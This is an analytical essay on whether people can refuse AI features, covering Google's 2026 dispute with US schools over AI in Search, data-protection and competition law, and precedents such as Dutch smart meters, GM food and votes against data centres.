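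An off switch doesn't in itself improve an AI feature, even if the switch works as described. It may help indirectly, because a company that sees many people turn off its message summaries has a reason to improve them. But some users may assume that a feature they can turn off is fairly safe to leave on, and so check fewer of the original messages. If the summaries are often wrong, those users were better off being suspicious.

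### How to test Mozilla's explanation

Enzor-DeMeo interprets Mozilla's experience to mean that people want to know they can turn AI off, even if they never do. This is plausible, since many people would be uneasy in a theatre without a fire exit, though they seldom use one. However, he reports only how many people used the switch, not whether trust changed after it was introduced. People who didn't use it may be reassured by it, indifferent to it or unaware of it.

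The backlash against Mozilla may have eased partly for reasons other than the off switch. The company had also promised that AI features would ask before running, and some of the angriest users had already left. Mozilla markets itself on choice, so its users may care more about control than Gmail or WhatsApp users do.

A trial could separate these explanations. An email provider introducing AI summaries could turn them on for everyone and randomly assign users to one of three groups: no switch, a switch the provider never mentions, or the same switch with a clear message about it. If Enzor-DeMeo is right, trust should be highest among the people told about the switch, including those who never use it. If a switch helps only the people who use it, the message should matter only because it leads more people to use the switch.

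The researchers would have to measure trust in the firm and trust in the feature separately. For the firm, they could use Pew's question about confidence and record how many people let the provider use new kinds of data. For the feature, they could give volunteers from each group the same test messages, some with deliberately wrong summaries, and count how often they opened the original. If the people with a switch trusted the firm more and caught just as many errors, the switch would have done no obvious harm, but if they caught fewer, it would have made them overconfident.

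The researchers would also have to keep surveying people who turned the summaries off. If 700 of 1,000 users trust the provider and 100 of the other 300 turn the summaries off, 78 percent of the remaining 900 will trust the provider, up from 70 percent of the original group, although nobody has changed their mind. Companies that survey only the people who use a feature could easily mistake this for a rise in trust.

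The trial would not need to be very large. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 33 percent of Americans had at least some confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. Detecting a rise to 38 percent would take roughly 1,400 people in each group, by the usual statistical standards. If 4 percent of people changed a setting, as in Firefox, they could account for at most 4 of those 5 points, even if every one of them went from distrust to trust. At least 1 point would have to come from people who never used the switch.

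The provider would need to run the trial for months, because a new switch may please people only until the next update. It would also have to avoid publicity, or users in the control group would hear about the switch and might trust the company less for leaving them out. A small provider might find this easier than Google, whose users would probably post about the switch on Reddit within a day.

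## Can AI be separated from the product, and can firms be made to do it?

A company can offer an off switch only if the product still works without the AI. Google says it cannot take AI out of its search engine, and in November 2026 it told American schools that they could have Google Search with AI or not at all. If Google is right, there is little point in asking it for a setting that turns off AI Overviews, but if it is wrong, the question is whether any law would require Google to provide one.

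### Google's dispute with American schools

Google dominates classroom technology in the United States. Schools lend students its inexpensive Chromebook laptops, and teachers hand out and collect work in Google Classroom. In August 2026, Google turned on its Gemini chatbot by default for many K-12 students (kindergarten through high school). According to *Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026), Google had previously let schools turn Gemini on only for students aged 18 or older.

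In *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, Torney objected that Google kept adding features to student accounts and leaving schools' IT staff to notice. Torney assesses AI products for the Youth AI Safety Institute, which had rated Gemini "high risk" for children. The Next Web reported in August that schools also had no setting that turned off the AI in Google Search but kept the search results. They could block Google's site altogether, but Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education doubted that any school could tell children not to search the web.

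In September the country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced one-year bans on students' use of generative AI, to give themselves time to write policies. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's covers all students on school devices. Google Search conflicted with both bans because it put AI-written summaries above the results whether or not a school wanted them.

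Google changed its policy on 3 November. In *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026), Chris Phillips, who runs the company's education business, wrote that Google would turn off Gemini, Gemini in Classroom, Gemini Notebook and Google Search for all K-12 accounts until a school's administrators turned each product on. He wrote that Google had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, and that schools "should have control over AI in their classrooms" (quoted in Schwartz, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*, 2026).

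This was a real concession, because in August Google had made the decision for the schools, and under the new policy nothing would run until each school's administrators had chosen it. Google promised to share the details before the change, which LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools* (2026) dates to January 2027. Google was also adapting Search for students. If a student pastes in a physics problem or asks for help with a book report, a feature called Guided Learning prompts the student to work through it instead of giving the answer. According to Ross's *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (2026), schools that turn Search on will reportedly be able to choose this version over the ordinary one with open-ended AI chat.

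Phillips's post did not say explicitly that Search would come only with AI, but he told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that students at schools that ban AI would lose access to search. Ross points out that these schools would keep Classroom, Docs and Drive. A district that bans generative AI would still have to give up either the ban or the search engine its students were used to.

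Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using "its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI". New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, made a similar accusation, and Senator Bernie Sanders also criticised the policy, according to The Dispute Index's *Is Google forcing AI on schools through its Search policy?* (2026). On 9 November Senator Edward Markey wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) reported that Markey thought Google had put schools in an "impossible position" and urged Pichai to let them turn off AI on student accounts while keeping Search. Two days later students, teachers and parents protested outside Google's Chicago office.

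Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition making the same request as Markey. They complained that the press had reported the decision poorly and made Google look as if it were "punishing schools for not using AI". But they wrote that many students, parents and educators had concerns about AI in the classroom, and that Google's staff had a duty to listen.

Some districts had already started blocking the AI themselves. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, told a meeting of the board's AI committee on 13 November that Google was trying to "hold school districts hostage". By the following Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from searches on students' devices. The district made no announcement, and a parents' group found out by collecting videos of children's screens. The district later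 said it had suspended the summaries temporarily, reportedly using a third-party app. Fairfax County in Virginia developed browser plug-ins for the same purpose.

Los Angeles had also blocked AI Mode for students at the start of the school year. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, reminded the committee that the district could also leave Google Search, saying, "We can change the default search engine literally overnight."

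On 1 December parents from eight states sued Google in a federal court in Marshall, Texas. *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they are suing on behalf of themselves and 11 children and want the case to cover American students and parents generally. They are not asking for money. *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that they want the court to make Google either remove Gemini from its education products or let schools and parents control whether students interact with AI. If the court granted the second request, it would still have to settle what happens when a school wants AI and a parent refuses it.

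Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the parents, lists psychological, educational, economic and privacy harms. No court has yet tested these allegations. Google said it gives schools control over classroom technology and would review the claims, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026).

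On the same day, dozens of lawmakers, including Democratic representatives Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate. They wrote that Google appeared to be using its dominance in search to overtake competitors that sell AI tutoring. Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, told senators that the agency took the issue "very, very seriously", but would not say whether it had opened an investigation.

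### Is it possible to take the AI out?

When Phillips describes Search and AI as "deeply integrated", he could mean that Google cannot separate them, that Search would be worse without AI, or that separating them would be bad for business, and each claim needs different evidence.

Whether AI can technically be separated from a product depends on what counts as AI. Google has long used machine learning to rank pages, and could fairly say that little of its search engine would be left without it. But schools are objecting to the parts of Search that write answers for students, chiefly AI Overviews and AI Mode.

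Google already produces many search pages without AI summaries, showing just links and the older boxes of facts. For about ten months after it introduced AI Overviews in the United States, Google showed them to adults but not to teenagers. Michigan Tech's *Google Workspace restrictions for minors*, a help page, similarly lists the early AI version of Search among the services that Google closed to school accounts belonging to under-18s.

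Google could reply that restoring the version of Search that served teenagers in 2024 might take months, because it rebuilt the search box around AI in May 2026 and the older version may no longer work. However, Google is already building a separate version of Search for student accounts, the one with Guided Learning, and it has built a control that keeps individual websites out of AI answers. A setting that hid AI Overviews from student accounts looks no harder to build than either. Ross, who has promoted educational technology since 1994, also concludes that the integration explains Google's reasons but doesn't prove that search without generative AI is impossible.

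The blocks in Los Angeles and Fairfax County are limited evidence that AI can be separated from the product. They show that students can use the results page perfectly well without the summary, but a plug-in that only hides the summary reveals little about how Google's own systems work. The blocks also apply only to devices a district controls.

The Web filter is better evidence, because Google builds it and runs it on its own servers. If Google let administrators limit student accounts to the filter's page of links, schools would have something close to what they want. A district that manages its students' browsers might already be able to make the filter the default for searches typed into Chrome's address bar. That would probably stop working once Google cut off the district's access to Search, since the filter is part of Search.

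### Would search without AI be worse, and for whom?

Google can fairly argue that search without AI would be a worse product, since people in its trials were more satisfied when they had AI summaries. A school that adopted the Web filter would also lose top news stories and Wikipedia summaries, which nobody had complained about.

But Google measured the satisfaction of people looking for answers, while a teacher may want students to spend longer finding them. Google partly accepts this. It told Ortutay and colleagues that it shared parents' and teachers' concern about students using AI to "shortcut learning", and it designed Guided Learning to address that concern. Google and the schools therefore disagree mostly about whether an AI tutor is a better remedy than no AI, and school boards normally decide educational questions like this. A district might be wrong to prefer plain links, but an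 answer engine's popularity with adults does not show this.

Google would also lose little information about how people react to AI Overviews if schools could turn them off. According to the parents' complaint, about 35 million American children use Google's products for school. Even if all of them lost AI Overviews, they would be 1.4 percent of the 2.5 billion people who see the summaries each month. The half a million students in Los Angeles would be 0.02 percent.

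### Would it pay?

Google's business reasons are the hardest to establish, because it has not published any and its critics are guessing. *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes a critic of educational technology who thinks Google is trying to "force people to use AI". The lawmakers suspect that Google wants to win the market for AI tutoring before its rivals do. Gonez thought the announcement was a response to the bans, since it came two months after the two largest districts announced them.

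Google's decision to turn Search off by default counts against the idea that it only wanted as many students as possible to use AI. If that were its only aim, it would have left everything on, as it did in August. Turning Search off risks losing whole districts to another search engine, though Google may expect few to leave. If Bickerstaff is right that schools can hardly tell children not to search the web, most administrators will turn Search back on and accept the AI that comes with it.

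Google may also worry that giving half a million students in Los Angeles an official setting for search without AI would make it harder to tell other users that AI Overviews are a core feature nobody can turn off. This is speculation, but it would explain why Google might refuse to add a setting it could build fairly cheaply.

Google's smaller rivals, such as DuckDuckGo and Microsoft's Bing, have the opposite incentive, because they can attract people who dislike Google's AI answers. If the obstacle is money, a customer or a regulator can make it more expensive for a firm to refuse than to agree, as the British competition regulator seems to have done over the opt-out for publishers.

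### What data protection law lets people refuse

The GDPR gives people in the European Union three rights that they might use against an AI feature. Article 7 lets people withdraw their consent at any time, and a company must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. So if an email provider asks for consent to read and summarise messages, the user can later withdraw it. But users have no consent to withdraw if the company relies on another legal ground, such as its "legitimate interests".

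Article 21 partly fills this gap. When a company relies on its legitimate interests, people can object for reasons connected with their own situation, and the company must stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Meta relied on legitimate interests to train its AI on the public posts of adults in Europe, and gave people a form for objecting. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to block the training. People who objected could keep their own posts out, but Meta went ahead with everyone else's.

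People who are not the company's customers also have this right. Nadia, the nurse whose email a colleague's software summarised, could in principle object to the provider's use of information about her, and so could her mother. In practice, Nadia would have to find out which provider had read the message, explain why her situation outweighed the provider's reasons, and do the same for every other provider her correspondents used.

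Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions such as when the person has explicitly agreed. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Very few AI features in consumer products come close to meeting this test. An email summary may mislead Nadia's colleague, but the colleague still fills in the rota. A system that marked exams or allocated school places without human involvement would be a much stronger case.

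The GDPR covers email summaries and AI training fairly well, because both depend on personal data. It does little for someone who dislikes AI Overviews, because it doesn't regulate whether search results appear as a list of links or a paragraph of text. Searchers could object to Google using their past searches to personalise the paragraph, but Google could comply and still show them an unpersonalised one.

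California's rules on automated decisions are narrower still. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a significant decision about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The business must notify the people affected and usually let them opt out, though it need not offer an opt-out if they can appeal to a human with the power to change the decision. The state's privacy regulator completed the rules in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

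California's right to opt out does not cover an AI Overview or an email summary, because neither makes a decision of this kind. The regulator also excludes spam filters and spell-checkers, as long as they do not replace human decisions. An earlier draft would have let people refuse some uses of their data for AI training, but the regulator dropped that part. The rules apply to businesses but not to public school districts, so a student in Los Angeles could not use them against the district.

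### What competition law can do

The accusation that Google is forcing AI on schools resembles a claim of tying, which means supplying one product only to customers who also take another. A US court first has to decide whether there are two products. Since a 1984 Supreme Court case, this has depended mainly on whether customers want them separately, and the school districts are unusually clear evidence that some do. A court would also ask whether Google has enough market power to force the combination on customers. The 2024 ruling that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search would help show that it does, if the ruling survives Google's appeal.

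Showing that competition suffers would be harder. The lawmakers argue that Google's rivals in AI tutoring will lose out, but a school that turns on Google Search can still buy another company's tutor. A parent who wants no AI at all is not a competitor and has not lost the chance to buy a rival's product. The WhatsApp cases showed that a regulator can restore competition between AI assistants without helping anyone who wants to avoid them.

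Microsoft's dispute over its Internet Explorer browser is the closest precedent for the argument that a company cannot separate a feature from its product. Microsoft supplied the browser with Windows and told an American court in the late 1990s that it was part of the operating system. The trial judge replied that an ordinary uninstall had removed it from Windows 95 in under 90 seconds. Microsoft objected that this had only hidden the browser and left most of its code in place. Google could make much the same objection to the blocks in Los Angeles.

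In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had broken the law partly by leaving Internet Explorer off the list of programs that Windows 98 users could remove. The court accepted that combining software can benefit customers, and told the lower court to weigh those benefits before deciding whether tying the browser to Windows was itself illegal. The government then dropped the tying claim, but the settlement that ended the case required Microsoft to let computer makers and users hide its browser and similar programs, though the code could stay installed. American competition law has therefore once produced something like an off switch, but only after years of litigation and only because the browser threatened a rival, Netscape.

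In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same price for it as for the full version, and hardly anybody bought it. Search without AI would probably be more popular in schools, where some districts have already asked for it. But the Windows case shows that a regulator can establish that two products should be separated and still design a remedy that few people use.

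The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest technology companies since 2024, requires companies that control major operating systems to let people easily uninstall apps, unless an app is essential to the device. This right does not depend on proving harm to a particular rival. It covers a separate AI app on a phone or a Windows computer, but not an AI feature inside another app, such as the Meta AI button in WhatsApp or the summary above Google's results.

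### Consumer law, and the position of schools

Consumer law mostly regulates what companies tell people. Even if the Australian regulator wins its case against Microsoft, a company that describes its plans clearly could still charge more for the plan with AI. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but it would have to show that a practice causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. An unwanted AI summary is unlikely to meet that test by itself, but harm to children through a device their school requires them to use might, if the evidence supported the parents' claims.

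A 2019 EU directive on digital products comes closer to a right to refuse a change. A company may change an ongoing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed only if the contract gives a valid reason, the change costs the customer nothing extra, and the company explains it clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for a customer, that person can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. These rules also protect people who provide personal data instead of paying.

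Customers lose this right to cancel if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to offer an off switch but doesn't require one. To use the right against an AI feature, a customer would have to show that the feature made the service worse, and many people would disagree. The right also adds little for free services, because people can usually leave them anyway.

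Schools cannot rely on most of these rights because the laws protect individuals or consumers, and a school district is neither. Their strongest legal protection comes from laws on student data. In 2019 Google's YouTube paid $170 million to American regulators for illegally collecting information about children under 13. New York goes further and requires companies that handle student data to sign privacy agreements with school districts.

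Because Google had not signed suitable agreements for some of its services, New York State told school districts to turn those services off for students. Rochester City School District's *Important Update on Student Access to Google Additional Services* set 24 March 2025 as the date for disabling YouTube, Translate and Earth, among others. Ithaca City School District told families that students would keep Gmail, Drive and Docs.

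Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* also lists Search among its additional services, so a state might use a law like New York's against AI Overviews if Google refused to sign an agreement covering them. But such a law sets when a school must turn a service off, which Google already lets schools do, and does not require Google to supply Search without the AI.

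## Does denying refusal make AI adoption politically fragile?

Most people who don't want an AI feature have no legal right to make the company remove it, but they can vote. One prediction is that people who cannot opt out of AI features will support candidates, laws or local bans that restrict or slow AI.

Denying refusal makes AI adoption politically fragile only if people resent a feature because they cannot turn it off, this resentment affects how they vote, and enough of them feel this way to change the law. It must also be true that an off switch would have prevented some of the opposition. Voters' dislike of AI would not be enough to show this, because they may dislike it for reasons that no setting would change.

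Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives a reason to expect that denying refusal makes AI adoption politically fragile. Hirschman, an economist, argued that unhappy customers can leave or complain, and that when leaving is easy, the most demanding customers tend to leave quietly instead of staying to fight. An off switch is an easy way out, so a company that offers one may lose some of its angriest critics.

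### Smart meters in the Netherlands

In January 2008 the Dutch government proposed to put a smart meter in every home. The meters would send the grid operator gas readings every hour and electricity readings every 15 minutes. Anyone who refused one would face a fine of up to 17,000 euros or up to six months in prison, according to *Smart metering and privacy in Europe* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2012). Slides by van Elburg for the European Council for an Energy Efficient Economy explain that the meters were to be compulsory because planners expected only 30 percent of households to take one voluntarily, too few to make the project pay.

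The lower house passed the bills in July 2008. The Dutch consumers' association then commissioned a study from Cuijpers and Koops themselves, who concluded that compulsory meters with such detailed readings would violate the right to private life. The readings can reveal when people sleep, cook and leave the house. On 7 April 2009 the Senate, especially alarmed by the prison term, refused to pass the bills unless the government changed them.

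The revised law, passed in February 2011, let households keep the old meter or take a smart one with remote reading switched off. They could also accept a limited set of readings, or agree to more detailed ones and withdraw that agreement later.

Few Dutch households refused smart meters when grid operators installed them at almost 600,000 addresses in 2012 and 2013. *Voorzienings- en leveringszekerheid energie* (2014), a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken, reports that 1.7 percent refused a meter and 0.6 percent had remote reading switched off. The economics minister had considered ending the right to refuse, but consultants calculated that this would leave the project 29 million euros worse off. Reluctant households would have had their new meters' remote functions switched off, so the operators would have paid for smart meters without getting the benefits.

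Refusals rose later. In a 2020 survey by the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, 8 percent of people offered a smart meter had refused it and another 2 percent had had remote reading switched off (*Marktbarometer Aanbieding Slimme Meters*, 2021). Privacy had decided the matter in the Senate, but it was not among the main reasons these people gave. They mostly said they were happy with the old meter, thought a smart one could be a disadvantage for owners of solar panels, saw no use for it, or had read that it was unreliable.

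By 2024, 90 percent of Dutch households had a smart meter, according to *Smart meter roll-out across the EU-27 and Norway in 2024* (2025) by ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency. That is three times the share the planners had feared. The default effect may explain part of the difference, because operators offered every household a meter and people had to act to refuse it.

The Dutch government has since taken back the right to refuse the meter itself, though households can still refuse the data collection that led to the defeat of the first bills. Since 1 January 2026, a new energy law has required households to replace their remaining old meters. The grid operators' association, Netbeheer Nederland (2025), explains that a meter must be able to measure separately the electricity a home uses and the electricity it feeds back. People who keep refusing face penalties of 300 to 1,650 euros,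 and the process can then start again (Jacobs, *Dutch households that fail to switch to smart energy meters face fines*). In February 2026, the climate minister confirmed in a written answer to parliament that households can still have remote reading switched off (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026).

The Dutch Senate stopped the bills before most households had received an offer of a smart meter. The opposition came from a consumer organisation, two legal scholars and the senators themselves, who are elected by provincial councillors rather than ordinary voters. The book chapter *Responsible innovation for smart metering standardisation* is therefore not quite right to attribute the early failure to consumers who did not accept a meter designed without regard for privacy and informed consent. Compulsion also worked in Italy and Spain, which gave households no general right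 to refuse and where 100 and 99 percent of households, respectively, have smart meters.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

American farmers began growing genetically modified (GM) soybeans commercially in 1996, and traders shipped them to Europe mixed with ordinary ones. Many processed foods contain soya, so European shoppers couldn't tell which products contained the new beans or easily avoid them.

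In 1996, two British supermarket chains started selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than ordinary purée and for a time sold better. Shoppers could refuse it, yet it did not survive the backlash against GM soya, which suggests that the ability to refuse was not all that mattered.

Opposition to GM food grew quickly in 1998 and 1999, helped by a disputed British experiment in which rats ate GM potatoes. The supermarket chain Iceland took GM ingredients out of its own-brand food in 1998, the large chains followed in 1999, and GM tomato purée disappeared from shops too. From the late 1990s until 2004, EU governments approved no new GM crops. Since 2004, EU law has required a label on food with GM ingredients, unless the GM content is an accidental trace of up to 0.9 percent. Few European shops now sell food with that label.

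The sociologist Rachel Schurman, in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), argues that the structure of the food industry helped anti-GM activists. Supermarkets competed fiercely and sold much of their food under their own names, so a campaign against one chain could frighten the others. A few worried retailers could refuse GM food on behalf of millions of shoppers, who therefore did not need to win an election. But the retailers refused only what customers could see. European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, and the meat, milk and eggs need no label.

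This case supports the prediction better than the smart meters do, since people who could not avoid a product ended up with a law about it. But Americans ate the same unlabelled soya for years with much less protest. In *Worlds Apart?* (1999), Gaskell, Bauer, Durant and Allum found that Europeans trusted their regulators less than Americans did and had more menacing ideas about GM food. The "mad cow disease" crisis, in which the British government had long assured people that beef was safe, was also recent. Denying people a choice may therefore have mattered mainly where they already distrusted the authorities.

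### Facebook's News Feed

On 5 September 2006, Facebook began showing all its users a running list of their friends' activity on the site, called News Feed, without asking them first. Facebook then had fewer than ten million users, most of them students. Within days, about 700,000 people had joined a protest group, which grew partly because News Feed showed people when their friends joined.

Mark Zuckerberg apologised three days after the launch. Facebook added settings that let people keep some of their activity out of their friends' feeds, but did not let them turn the feed off. In *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck* (2008), the researcher danah boyd points out that friends could already see most of this activity by visiting one another's pages. People felt exposed because Facebook now delivered it to all their friends at once.

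The protest soon faded. According to David Kirkpatrick's *The Facebook Effect* (2010), people viewed 12 billion pages on Facebook in August 2006 and 22 billion in October. Students returned to university in those weeks and Facebook opened to the general public in late September, so News Feed cannot explain all of the increase. Still, there was no sign that users left in large numbers, and no legislature took up the protesters' cause.

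Something like an off switch came much later. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a version of their feeds that does not rely on profiling the user. The feeds themselves remain, and lawmakers were responding mostly to newer worries, such as disinformation and the effect of feeds on young people.

### Why the outcomes differed

The opponents of smart meters and GM food each won over someone who could refuse on everyone's behalf. Dutch senators could block a bill and supermarkets could stop selling GM food, whereas Facebook users who objected to News Feed could appeal only to Facebook. The size of the protests does not explain the different results, since News Feed drew one of the largest and survived unharmed.

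The products also differed in their benefits. Unlabelled soya offered shoppers no benefit they could notice, so they lost nothing by refusing it. News Feed quickly became useful to the people who had complained about it. AI summaries resemble News Feed in this respect, because many people find them convenient, as Google's trials also suggest.

Compulsion by the state can also be easier to oppose than compulsion by a company. The Dutch government needed parliament's approval for its meters, so opponents knew where and when to object. Google needed no such approval to turn on AI Overviews, so opponents would have to persuade a legislature to start a conflict it could easily avoid, which is much harder than persuading it to reject a bill already under consideration.

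School districts are the closest equivalent in AI to the supermarkets. They choose software for millions of children, and the dispute over Google Search shows they can make a large company change its plans, though not yet as much as they want.

### The votes against data centres

The strongest sign of political trouble for AI came on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026)). The side favouring data centres won only one.

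Ohio had 21 of the measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists some of the results. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and those in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres. All seven votes in Illinois also went against the industry.

Data centres were an issue in larger races too. Sherrod Brown made them central to his successful Senate campaign in Ohio and called his opponent "the face of data centers". In Texas, the incoming senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that is approaching a projected cost of 3.3 billion dollars. Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor, had called for a pause on building data centres until the legislature could meet (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot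 Across the US, and They Lost*). But Democrats did well generally that day, so it is hard to know how many votes the issue won for any of these candidates.

Opponents of data centers gave mostly local and material reasons. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on the grid. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds energy bills and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger over utility costs and pollution, and describes a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers. A Texas organizer told Ruddock that rural voters resented officials who closed schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers".

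None of these reasons is about unwanted AI features. A master switch in Gmail would not noticeably lower anyone's electricity bill or make a generator quieter. The dispute over Google Search in schools cannot have changed many votes either, because Google announced its policy on election day.

Voters may have had motives they did not mention to reporters. Someone tired of Copilot buttons might vote against a data centre out of frustration, since it is perhaps the only thing connected with AI that ever appears on their ballot. Nobody seems to have measured this. Data centres were already an issue in the November 2025 elections, but Fortune (2025) noted afterwards that there were no exit polls yet to show whether people had voted with data centres in mind.

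The 41 votes do not represent the whole country, because they took place where opponents were organised enough to get a measure on the ballot. That probably made the industry's chances worse than average. A company that loses in Conneaut can try to build somewhere else, and Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres. But a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones, so opposition extends beyond a few towns.

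If voters slow the spread of AI, they may do it by limiting where companies can build data centers, for reasons that have little to do with consent. AI adoption could then be politically fragile even if every product let people easily turn off its AI features.

### What lawmakers have proposed

If resentment of forced features were reaching legislatures, some politicians should be trying to win votes with bills that require companies to provide an off switch for AI built into other products. American state lawmakers introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). But a bill requiring an off switch is hard to find in the news, although a minor state bill could easily have gone unreported.

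The bills that did attract attention deal mostly with harm, children, jobs and data. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would treat chatbots as consumer products and make their providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care. It would also restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reported that A5607 and another bill, A5090, which dates from May, were still in committee in mid-November. Going by Giella's account, neither would let people remove a chatbot from a product. But a company that might have to pay for any harm its chatbot did would have a reason to hesitate before adding one to an app whose users had not asked for it.

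California's legislature went further on AI at work, passing a bill, SB 947, that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). It would not entitle workers to turn off the AI in their own email.

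Some proposals would require consent for the use of data, but not for AI features. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require companies to get express consent before training AI on people's personal data or copyrighted work. It had not reached a vote by the end of that year. In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill requiring browsers to include, from January 2027, a setting that tells websites not to sell or share the user's personal information. He had vetoed a similar bill a year earlier. The law does not cover AI features, but it shows that legislators can require software companies to offer an opt-out setting.

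McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have also tried to write state chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. EFF, a civil liberties group that wants people to be able to refuse AI, opposes the CHATBOT Act, a federal proposal that Mullin (2026) criticises in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. People who agree that users should have a choice may therefore oppose a law that claims to protect those users.

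The lack of bills requiring an off switch is only moderate evidence against the prediction. Legislators often take years to notice a complaint, and the schools dispute has given them a new reason to look at this one. After the midterms, Senator Markey, who had pressed Google to let schools use Search without AI, joked that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). So far, forced AI has come closest to national politics through schools, which buy software for children, much as GM food did through supermarkets.

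### People use AI and dislike it at the same time

Americans used chatbots far more in 2026 than in 2024, even though Pew's surveys found that they worried about the pace of AI and lacked confidence in the companies behind it. This growth suggests that disliking AI does not lead directly to refusing it.

Approval is not falling on every measure. In polling that the Foundation for American Innovation published in July 2026, 42 percent of voters expected AI to be more helpful in the future and 39 percent expected it to be more harmful. The share who said AI made them feel worried had fallen over three years to about four in ten. The people who used AI tools most were the most optimistic, perhaps because using AI makes people more optimistic or because optimists use it more.

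People who use AI also have a reason to defend it. A politician who promised to ban AI summaries would have to explain the ban to the many people who read them, while promising an off switch would upset hardly anybody. It is a little surprising that so few politicians promise one.

Rising use does not make AI safe from voters, however. An Ohioan who uses ChatGPT can still oppose a data centre, just as someone who drives every day can vote against a motorway next to their house. Voters' complaints about AI also tend to concern large issues. In the same polling, they worried most about whether they could trust AI models, and next about losing jobs. When they had to choose, they leaned towards economic disruption as a greater worry than AI escaping human control. A missing opt-out setting in a search engine is minor by comparison, and people seldom choose a candidate over a minor issue.

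A weaker version of the prediction is consistent with these facts. Forced features may rarely decide a vote but still make people more likely to believe the worst of AI companies, so that they side against the industry when a larger issue comes up. The GM food case fits this version, since Europeans who already distrusted the authorities reacted more strongly to a product they could not avoid.

### What would count as evidence

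The simplest evidence would be bills that cite forced features. Researchers could read sponsors' statements and hearing testimony, and count how often people complain that they could not turn a feature off. A bill requiring an off switch would be good evidence even if it failed, provided its supporters took up the issue because of products they use and not because of a campaign by a rival such as DuckDuckGo.

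Polls could link product grievances to votes, but a simple link would mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pollster asks 1,000 voters whether they resent AI features they cannot turn off and whether they voted against a data centre. Half of the voters are worried about AI in general and half are not:

| Voters | Number | Resent forced features | Share voting against the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
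| Worried about AI | 500 | 300 | 80%, whether or not they resent forced features |
| Not worried | 500 | 100 | 40%, whether or not they resent forced features |

Of the 400 people who resent forced features, 280 voted against the data centre, or 70 percent. Of the other 600, 320 did, or 53 percent. The 17-point gap arises because people who worry about AI are more likely both to resent the features and to vote against the data centre. Within the worried half and within the unworried half, resentment makes no difference to the vote. The pollster, seeing only the gap, might wrongly conclude that forced features turn voters against the industry.

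An experiment would avoid this problem. A pollster could tell a random half of respondents, truthfully, that Google offers no setting to turn off AI Overviews, and tell the others about a product that lets users turn off its AI features, such as Firefox. Everyone would then answer the same questions about data centres, AI laws and candidates. If the group told about Google were noticeably more willing to restrict AI, the prediction would have some support. The effect might fade within days, so the pollster should ask again a month later.

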